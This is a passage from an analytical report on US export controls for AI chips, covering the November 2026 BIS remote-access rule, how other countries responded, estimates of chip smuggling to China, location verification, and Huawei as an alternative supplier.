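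BIS gradually narrowed the opinion but did not replace it. Its May 2025 warning covered only some training for Chinese firms, and the remote-user screening it announced in the Federal Register in January 2026 applied only to licensed H200-class chips. A data center in Malaysia that had never needed a license could still rent computing power to most Chinese customers.

The rule that closed most of the gap appeared on November 16, 2026, and took effect on November 19. Four days before its release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer criticism of its handling of chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had both directed and written the rule. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in Stan (2026), *US curbs China's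 remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The rule replaces the term "AI" used in earlier rules with "Super Intelligence" (SI), so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip above the existing thresholds.

BIS regulated the supply of chips based on whom the data center will serve, without declaring that renting out a chip is an export of the chip. A company that ships an H100 to Johor needs a license if it knows that the data center there will provide a lot of computing power to Chinese firms, much as a company that ships chemicals may need one if it knows the buyer makes weapons. Wiley concludes that the rule significantly narrows the old opinion but does not entirely overturn it.

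### Section 744.24

The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer an advanced AI chip, or a computer containing one, when the supplier knows the chip will be used in a data center that gives companies based in Country Group D:5 or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as a Chinese customer. BIS will decide applications case by case.

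In H100s the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

With Nvidia's newer GB300, at roughly 60,000 TPP, it comes to 200 chips, which fit in three racks. Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 760 H100s would take more than four years at full speed. But DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. On 760 of them, that would take

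2,800,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,700 hours

or about five months, if the smaller cluster worked as efficiently. The threshold thus puts the largest training runs far out of reach at any one site, while leaving room for ordinary business and for models of the kind that made DeepSeek famous in early 2025.

BIS counts "linked data centers" together so that an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a Chinese customer over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The linking rule is less effective against a Chinese laboratory that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies. The laboratory could hardly train one large model across them, but it could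 run a finished model on all 7,000.

BIS also covered chips that are already abroad. If a data center starts serving Chinese firms above the threshold after the chips have arrived, the owner or operator needs a license, because BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. This applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale, such as a company that bought its servers second-hand.

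The controls also reach chips built into larger products. Suppose a German manufacturer sells a containerized data center for $2 million, including $240,000 worth of American-made chips. The American share is 12 percent, and the EAR usually do not count US content below 25 percent. Under section 744.24, that exception does not apply when someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use, and BIS applies the controls to the chips inside the container.

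Operators that were already renting to Chinese firms above the threshold must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue. Those that do not will "face future export restrictions". BIS threatens to withhold future chips but does not mention fines for the existing rentals, perhaps because a company that relied on the 2009 opinion would have a good defense. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones, but Morrison Foerster finds BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable.

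Commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests videos or products, need no license because BIS considers them less of a security threat. But an operator often cannot see what its customers compute, so it may have little besides the customer's word that 2,000 chips are ranking videos and not training a language model. The control also covers only exports, reexports and in-country transfers, which the EAR define as transfers within a foreign country. It therefore seems to exclude chips that have never left the United States, and BIS's summary refers to overseas data centers. A Chinese firm's rental may need a license in Malaysia but not in the United States, where American authorities can at least monitor the data center.

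The 2026 controls apply to data centers "wherever located", depending on where the customer is based. Data centers already serving affected customers have 90 days, and shipments already on the way have a separate, conditional grace period of 30 days. Some early press accounts got the scope wrong, including *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), which described restrictions on data centers located in embargoed countries and 90 days for companies with pending sales.

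### Licenses for five countries

The rule's other main addition is a license requirement for sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS justifies the list by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser, a much easier process than the diffusion rule's yearly review by four departments.

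A supplier needs no license when the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided that the supplier reports the transactions monthly. The diffusion rule would have limited an American cloud company to placing 7 percent of its computing power in Malaysia, but the new rule sets no ceiling. A Japanese or French cloud company, which could have sought nearly worldwide approval under the diffusion rule, now needs a license to build in the same places.

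There is a security case for the exclusion, because American courts and prosecutors can reach an American company's records and executives, and the company has more to lose. But BIS bases the exclusion on where a company is headquartered, not on any security standard, so an American start-up renting a data hall in Jakarta qualifies and a Singaporean telecoms company does not, however careful it is.

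If a chip's designer is in a country that needs a license, BIS has also given the factory fewer ways to rebut the presumption that it is making a controlled data center chip. Those countries apparently now include the five, so a Malaysian start-up designing a chip for cars may have more trouble persuading TSMC to make it.

BIS also told governments that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It listed possible consequences, including import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the export control system. Import restrictions could hurt unrelated businesses, such as Malaysian furniture makers, because of one data center's conduct. They also give a government a reason to enforce American rules that its own parliament never adopted.

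### An operator in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company with a data center in Johor, Malaysia, bought 5,000 H100s in 2025, when it needed no license. It rents 2,000 to an AI laboratory in Beijing, 500 to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese online shop, and 2,500 to Malaysian banks and universities.

The laboratory's share is

2,000 × 15,800 = 31,600,000 TPP

or more than two and a half times the threshold. To keep this customer, the operator must have a license by February 17. It could instead cut the laboratory back to 700 chips, or about 11.1 million TPP, which looks safe until the online shop comes into the sum. The shop's 500 chips add 7.9 million, for a total of 19 million. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as an aggregate over what a data center provides to such companies, whereas Wiley refers to computing power provided to "an entity". A cautious operator will add its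 Chinese customers together.

The shop's chips may not count if it uses them only to recommend products, but they will if it later uses them to train a chatbot. The operator therefore needs some way to find out, such as a contract that requires the shop to report the change.

The banks can remain customers without a new license. But the rule covers indirect access, so the operator has to ask whether any of its local customers resells computing power. If a consultancy in Kuala Lumpur rents 1,000 chips and resells access to a firm in Shenzhen, the Johor company is indirectly serving a Chinese customer.

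Suppose the operator then orders another 1,000 H100s for the banks alone. It needs a license because the chips are going to Malaysia. If the building still serves the Beijing laboratory above the threshold, section 744.24 also applies to the order, because the chips will be used in a data center of the kind it describes. Serving the laboratory thus makes it harder for the operator to serve Malaysian customers. A second site in Indonesia would not help if the operator networked the two to share work, because BIS would then count them as one.

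An American cloud company next door faces a different position:

| New business in Johor | Malaysian operator | American operator |
|---|---|---|
| Imports 1,000 H100s for a Malaysian bank | License | No license, but the supplier reports monthly |
| Rents 2,000 H100s to a laboratory in Beijing | License | License |
| Rents 500 H100s to that laboratory, with no other Chinese customers | No license for the rental | No license for the rental |

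The laboratory gains nothing by switching to the American supplier next door, but the banks may. If their Malaysian supplier has to wait months for permission, they can sign with the American one this week. The Malaysian owners could get the same treatment as the American supplier by selling control to an American parent. As with G42, changing the company's national ties may be the easiest way to satisfy Washington.

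The rule fits its security purpose when the customer is Chinese, since American and Malaysian operators then need the same license. In the bank's order, no customer is a security concern, and the remaining risk is that someone might move the chips out of the building. The license lets BIS review that risk before the sale, but only competitors of American companies face the delay.

### First reactions

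The governments in Southeast Asia that commented in the first days did not dispute Washington's right to make the rule. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports a joint statement in which Singapore's digital and trade ministries said they were talking to affected companies and American officials, including about how to "facilitate trusted access" for Singaporean firms. They also said that Singapore did not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' laws, including export controls. In that wording, the ministries treat American controls as foreign law that Singapore respects but has not adopted.

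Thailand went a little further. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country was prepared for the rule and did not want to be a hub for moving these goods to China (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). She promised closer scrutiny of the companies involved, especially data centers. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking its industry how it would affect operations and investment. Malaysia's trade ministry had announced three days before the rule appeared that it was checking whether anyone had reexported chips from the country.

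These are diplomatic statements from the first days, and governments that plan to bargain rarely begin with a protest. Still, they resemble what Simmons expected, with smaller countries accepting the leader's decision and negotiating over the details. Singapore, in requesting trusted access, is in effect asking for something like the Emirati list of approved buyers. The timing also weakened the governments' position, because the rule followed within days of reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. A government that objected loudly would have seemed to be defending smugglers.

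Operators were more inclined to wait. Serene Nah, who heads the Asia-Pacific business of the American data center company Digital Realty, pointed out that the 2026 rule was "still an interim rule". Companies that ignored the diffusion rule's deadline in 2025 correctly guessed that it would be withdrawn. Waiting is riskier this time, because the new rule is already in force and the administration that would have to withdraw it also issued it.

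### What Chinese laboratories stand to lose

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, shows how far a Chinese laboratory had come before the rule. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and announced that it would publish them. Woodward and Rogoyski summarize a joint British and American government test of the model's hacking skills on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Google's browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for the best earlier open model. It never gained full control of the target program, while the best closed models did so in about 20 of the 41 cases.

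The rule makes it harder, but not impossible, for such a laboratory to rent Nvidia chips abroad. Moonshot could rent up to the threshold from each of several unconnected operators. It could also apply for a license or, it seems, rent inside the United States if a provider accepted it. Enforcement abroad is also uncertain. The rule is likely to hinder training more than running finished models, because training needs many chips in one place and the threshold applies per data center.

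### Comments and bills

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. Licenses for existing operators are due 29 days after the comment period closes, so BIS would have to act quickly for a comment to help those operators.

Congress could give the rental controls a clearer legal basis. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act to cover remote access to controlled items alongside exports, reexports and transfers. Section 744.24 has to reach rentals indirectly, through the chip's delivery or a change in its use. An explicit power would let BIS regulate rentals directly, and it might also let a future administration defend an order like the one to Anthropic. In the meantime, companies can cite the House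 vote to argue that BIS lacks this power, because Congress would hardly need to add a power that BIS already had.

Other proposals target chip sales to China that the administration itself has allowed. Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule with a claim that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of Nvidia's newest chips but not of the H200. After Trump approved H200 sales, the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block exports of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers first. Congress left it out of the defense bill in December 2025, and BIS then adopted a milder version as a condition of H200 licenses.

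Bills that have not passed by the end of this Congress on January 3, 2027 will lapse. A statute would matter to third countries mainly because it is harder to reverse than a rule. BIS can drop section 744.24 with another notice in the Federal Register, as it did with the diffusion rule, but a law would bind the next administration until Congress changed it.

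## How far are the rules obeyed abroad?

Most large companies that own AI chips obey the American rules because they have too much to lose. Foreign governments cooperate selectively and under their own laws. But *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The true number could be less than half or more than double that.

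### Companies with a lot to lose

Those 660,000 H100-equivalents are only about 3 percent of the world's stock. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025. None of the five appears among the alleged smugglers in Epoch AI's list of cases.

Smaller companies abroad face pressure from their suppliers and lenders. Malaysian law does not require data centers to disclose their customers. But Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to no more than 49 percent of their services. Bankers told Teoh that by November 13, three days before BIS published its new license requirement, lenders had paused about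 half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers. One banker said that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you."

Nvidia's checks have limits, partly because the company profits from the sales it is checking and partly because a visit shows only that the servers were in the building that day. One broker said a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance maker was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI counts that order among its smuggling cases.

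### How a server gets to China

A Chinese buyer who cannot order a restricted server finds a broker, who finds a company in another country that can order it. This company may be a shell or a real technology firm with some genuine customers. It orders servers from a manufacturer and says it will use them itself or rent them out from its own racks. The manufacturer ships them to a country where the sale needs no license at the time.

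The company then resells the servers to a second country, sometimes with false customs papers, and a freight company takes them to Hong Kong or the mainland. Each step after the first may violate the EAR. But BIS can most easily question the manufacturer, which has a signed statement that everything is in order.

Singapore's prosecutors allege that, between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of a group of local companies called Aperia told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers the group was buying. The controller of another firm allegedly told Super Micro that his company would keep its servers and lease them out. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that servers from Dell and Super Micro went on to Malaysia.

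By November 13, 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. The latest defendant's two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight chips, a common design, that would be about 7,300 chips.

The prosecutors charged fraud and money laundering under Singapore law, not violations of American export rules, and their case rests on lies told to suppliers. A buyer who made no promise about the servers would not have committed this fraud. Still, Singapore's courts may end up punishing false answers to a question about the end user that suppliers ask largely because BIS holds them responsible.

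### The American cases

In the largest American case, the Justice Department accuses employees of Super Micro, a Californian server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which sent most of them on to China through brokers. According to the indictment, the front company could not have stored or used what it bought. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025.

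In a smaller case, the Texas company Hao Global diverted 1,776 H100s that are believed to have reached China, according to a plea deal. Another case involves a California company, ALX Solutions, and about 1,600 H100s. Smugglers can buy chips inside the United States without a license, so new license requirements for Malaysia or Singapore would not have stopped these purchases.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to establish that diversion has happened at all. It imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference is

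136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips

which, since most were of newer types, Epoch AI counts as about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

The missing chips may not have been smuggled, since they could be in storage or at a site that the catalogue left out. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired an American law firm to count its chips (Cheong 2026, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*). Renting computing power to Chinese customers would not necessarily have broken the rules either, since that was mostly legal before November 2026.

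The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company in person that month, and the Justice Department later took the lead in the investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

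The case became a scandal in November 2026, after reports of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former head of Megaspeed whom some American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the links. Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia reinstated him on November 23.

On the day of his return, BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. In its rule, BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. BIS can list a company without proving a violation, but this listing came about two years after the investigation began. Senior House Democrats have asked whether officials halted the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers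 Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The Justice Department's statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

### Counting smuggled chips

Nobody keeps records of the whole smuggling trade, so analysts infer its size from the parts that come to light. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2025) made an early attempt using press reports and online advertisements. It found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Judging by the sellers that stated their stock, the listings implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, since a seller can advertise chips it does not have. It estimated the trade for all of 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

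Epoch AI combined two separate estimates of how many chips were smuggled to China. One tracks chips diverted from the legal trade, starting with allegations in indictments and news reports that total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for half of these and Megaspeed for about two-fifths. Epoch AI lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling.

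The range is wide mainly because of this last step. Suppose 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived. The total then depends on the share of smuggling that comes to light:

| Share detected | Calculation | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 130,000 ÷ 0.80 | about 160,000 |
| 25 percent | 130,000 ÷ 0.25 | 520,000 |
| 10 percent | 130,000 ÷ 0.10 | 1,300,000 |

Epoch AI's central value for the detection rate of chip smuggling is about 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

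The other calculation starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI follows CNAS in assuming 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling somewhere between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Combining the lowest values gives under 8,000 chips, and combining the highest gives 1.8 million. Middling values give

75 sellers × 1,600 chips = 120,000 chips

or about 146,000 after an adjustment for chips that bypass these sellers.

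The published estimates, with 90 percent ranges, are:

| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates agree partly because they share inputs. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS assumptions about sellers. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000. That seems too strong, because its own range starts at 290,000 and so much of the evidence comes from Megaspeed.

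Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Smugglers have reason to lie to Malaysian customs but much less reason to lie to Chinese customs. If the $3.2 billion gap was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Super Micro case, it would come to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But some of the gap could have legal explanations, because countries often record the same trade differently, especially when goods travel through Hong Kong, and not every server contains a controlled chip.

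Investigators who rely on documents naming particular chips find far fewer. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, often as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, so they are better evidence of the routes than of the volume.

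### What other governments did

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but expects companies to take them into account, as its Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) explained in an account of the Megaspeed investigations. On November 24 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further and said Singapore and the United States were working out a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement." *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026) also quotes the prime minister as saying that Singapore had asked Washington for information and had not received all of it. If the mechanism works, American officials will get more access in Singapore without Singapore's parliament having to adopt the American rules.

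In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering it, according to Fortune (2025). Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips. Its customs officers have since seized 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, which the exporter had declared as computer components, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026).

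The permit looks like an attempt to avoid a harsher American rule. Earlier that July, Bloomberg had reported that the Commerce Department was drafting restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia also adopted only the part of the American policy that placed little burden on it. It controls chips leaving the country but requires no license to import them. It still lets data centers serve Chinese customers, who use about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity by industry estimates. But whatever the government's motive, Malaysian officers can enforce the permit, and unlike BIS, they can open a crate at the airport.

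Malaysia's permit held off American controls for 16 months, until BIS required licenses for the country in November 2026. Other governments may conclude that partial cooperation gains them little, though BIS could reply that Malaysia's controls were too narrow.

Poor communication also limits what governments can do. On November 10 Malaysia's trade minister said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence or formal request from abroad. By then the US government had been investigating the parent company for about two years.

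### How much can BIS check?

BIS checks buyers before it grants a license or after delivery, when an officer visits to see whether the goods are where they should be. Its 25 enforcement positions abroad must cover chips and everything else under the EAR, including machine tools and aircraft parts.

A full count of Megaspeed's equipment would take a long time. At eight chips per server, 136,000 chips fill 17,000 servers. An inspector who spent one minute on each serial number would need

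17,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 283 hours

or about seven working weeks, and would still not know whether anyone had swapped the chips inside. American officers also need the host government's consent to visit. Since 2022, BIS has tried to make refusal costly. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder, and after another 60 days it can move the company to the Entity List.

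Thin staffing also slows licensing for honest buyers. BIS took a little over a month on average to process an application in fiscal year 2023. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck in the agency's longest backlog in more than 30 years. The November 2026 rule adds applications from five more countries. A smuggler who buys through a false end user may never apply, so a longer queue mostly delays companies that follow the rules.

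### Could chips report where they are?

The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Sellers would have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had moved a chip without permission or tampered with it.

The most practical method uses the speed of light. A trusted computer in Singapore sends a chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the time the reply takes sets a limit on the distance:

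maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 300 km

If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometers of Singapore. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A slow reply does not prove that a chip has moved. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 kilometers, and it might still be in Johor on a congested network. The method can rule out distant locations because a smuggler can delay a signal but cannot speed it up. A chip that never connects to the internet sends no reply, but BIS could treat silence as a reason to visit, and it would know within days if 50,000 of one company's chips stopped answering.

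The method fails if someone extracts the secret key from a chip, because another machine in Johor could then respond in its place. Ansari argues that the hardware should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do with seals, rather than make it impossible. That seems a sensible standard for chips, since a smuggler with thousands would have to break each one without leaving a trace.

Location checks also don't show who is using a chip, so they would not have detected a laboratory in Beijing renting servers in Malaysia. They would not have prevented a false statement to a supplier either, although they might have exposed it once the servers moved.

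In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets customers track their own chips, including by location. A mandatory system could reduce Nvidia's sales. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chips, and buyers in other countries may not want chips that send information to a foreign government either.

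Power use is a cruder check that needs no change to the chips. Ansari notes that data centers already meter their electricity, which gives a rough measure of their computing. At about 2 kilowatts each, 50,000 modern chips would draw around 100 megawatts. A site that claims to run that many but uses far less power would need to explain the difference.

### Does smuggling simply move?

Critics of country-by-country controls argue that smugglers will route chips through countries where licenses are not required. The evidence partly supports them. C4ADS found shipments through India, which the November 2026 rule did not add to its list, but also through Vietnam, where BIS had required licenses since October 2023. Smuggling can also start in the United States, as the Hao Global case shows. In November 2026 a group of senators urged the Commerce Department to also address Chinese companies' American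 subsidiaries.

Moving smuggling routes to other countries takes money and time, and few places are as convenient as Singapore and Malaysia. An order for 5,000 chips looks more suspicious in a country with hardly any data centers than in Johor, which has many. New routes also need new companies, brokers and freight handlers, any of whom may talk to the police. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If controls on more countries push that price higher, Chinese laboratories get fewer chips for the same money, even if no route closes completely.

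The reply is convincing for large orders but less so for small ones. A dealer can send a few dozen chips through almost any airport, and a laboratory running finished models can buy them in small lots. Smuggling also depends as much on demand as on routes. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of chips into China between April and July 2025, after Washington had restricted the H20, which Chinese companies had been able to buy legally. Epoch AI says the black market seemed to weaken when Washington lifted that restriction in July, though it is unclear whether smuggling recovered after Beijing discouraged H20 purchases. One episode cannot show how strongly smuggling responds to the rules, but it suggests that tighter limits on legal sales make smuggling more profitable even as extra checks on third countries make it harder.

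## Can other countries do without American chips?

Countries can get around the American conditions by buying smuggled chips or by buying from another supplier. Washington can impose its conditions only while the second option is much worse than buying American chips. The value of a country's best alternative is b in the earlier bargaining illustration. Chinese chips are still a poor alternative for training the most advanced models, but a better one for running models that somebody else has trained, which is all that most governments and companies want to do.

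### What Huawei can make

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimated both companies' output for 2026 and compared the 950 with Nvidia's B300. The figures below are for the 950DT, the version with the faster memory:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their combined computing power | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 23 million H100-equivalents |
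| Chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| 4-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second |
| Rough price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei's output for the year would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. It would be only about a third larger than the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers may have moved into China by the end of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also estimated about 4 percent, using the more generous assumption that Huawei would make two million chips.

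At these prices, Nvidia's chip provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's but no more memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. Bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate text, because the chip must reread the model's weights for each word or part of a word. Huawei is therefore a more serious competitor for running models than for training them. But the $20,000 price is Epoch AI's assumption, and Huawei's less mature software probably lowers its chip's real performance. According to The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue*, DeepSeek delayed its V4 model for months while rewriting it to run on chips from Huawei and another Chinese company, Cambricon.

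Memory also limits how many chips Huawei can make. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor, and Chinese companies still produce little of it. Huawei has relied on Korean memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

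Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said this was the only way to overcome "the limitations of China's chip manufacturing technology", according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026*. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But Nvidia is improving faster, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail by three to four years until at least 2030.

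### The backfill argument

Opponents of the controls argue that Chinese companies will sell whatever American companies may not. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, released by the Washington think tank ITIF shortly before the diffusion rule's compliance date, argues that chip companies need foreign sales to fund each new generation of chips because the American market is too small. It says export limits cut that revenue and send customers to Chinese companies, which can spend the money on better chips. Nvidia made a similar point about China, saying the controls had left the data center market to "competitors such as Huawei", according to Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market*.

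In January 2025, Biden administration officials replied to opponents of the controls that China had no chips to spare for export. Evidence from 2026 supports the opponents' view of the market inside China, but mostly supports the officials' view of other countries.

Nvidia has lost most of its business in China. Tom's Hardware reports that analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market could fall to about 8 percent in the coming years, from 66 percent in 2024. They blamed both the American restrictions and pressure on Chinese companies to buy at home. Beijing also turned away most of the H200s that Washington had approved. Looser American rules would therefore probably not win the market back now, whatever effect they might have had in 2022.

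Outside China, Huawei had by August 2026 spent more than a year trying to sell Ascend chips without a single confirmed sale, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*. In 2025 it offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand of its second-best chips, because it could not make enough of the best ones. In 2026 it offered the Egyptian government 2,008 chips, of which 1,408 were from the 950 series and the rest either the same or older. If all of them were 950s, they would come to

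2,008 × 8,000 ≈ 16,000,000 TPP

or about 1,000 H100s. Under the diffusion rule, an Egyptian company could have imported 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Even so, the State Department tried to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. The Next Web points out that Huawei became the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment by starting with small orders in markets like this one.

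Huawei could fill quite a few such orders. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 320,000 of the 950DT, and a hundred training clusters the size of Egypt's would take 44 percent of them. But matching the computing power that Washington approved for G42 in November 2025 would take

2,100,000,000 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 262,000 chips

or 82 percent. Chinese customers want the same chips. The Deep Dive expected Huawei to make about 750,000 of the 950PR, the version with slower memory, and to fall short of demand anyway. The official reply of January 2025 therefore needs only a small correction, which is that Huawei now has enough to spare for showcase projects but not for a country that wants to become a large AI producer.

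Huawei's cloud business has also offered clusters of Ascend 950 chips for rent to overseas customers since November 30, 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Customers can therefore try the chips without buying any. But those who switch from an American cloud company to Huawei's would still be using a service that a foreign government can cut off, China's instead of the United States'.

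ITIF opposes the chip limits but supports the controls on chipmaking machines that Washington coordinated with Japan and the Netherlands. Those controls are a large part of the reason Huawei has so few chips to sell. Washington's power over a buyer in Cairo therefore depends partly on cooperation it had to negotiate.

### Models that anyone can download

A country can also get capable AI without training it, by running an open-weight model on its own chips. Chinese companies now publish many of the best open-weight models, including DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi K3. In June 2026 the US government was able to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in one evening, but it cannot do the same to a model that another government runs on its own servers.

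Running such a model takes far fewer chips than training it. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights takes up half a byte, a common compression, they need

2.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.5 = 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes

or 1.4 terabytes. An Ascend 950DT holds 144 gigabytes, so ten of them could hold the whole model. Serving thousands of users would take many more, but still nothing like the 100,000 chips of a leading developer's cluster.

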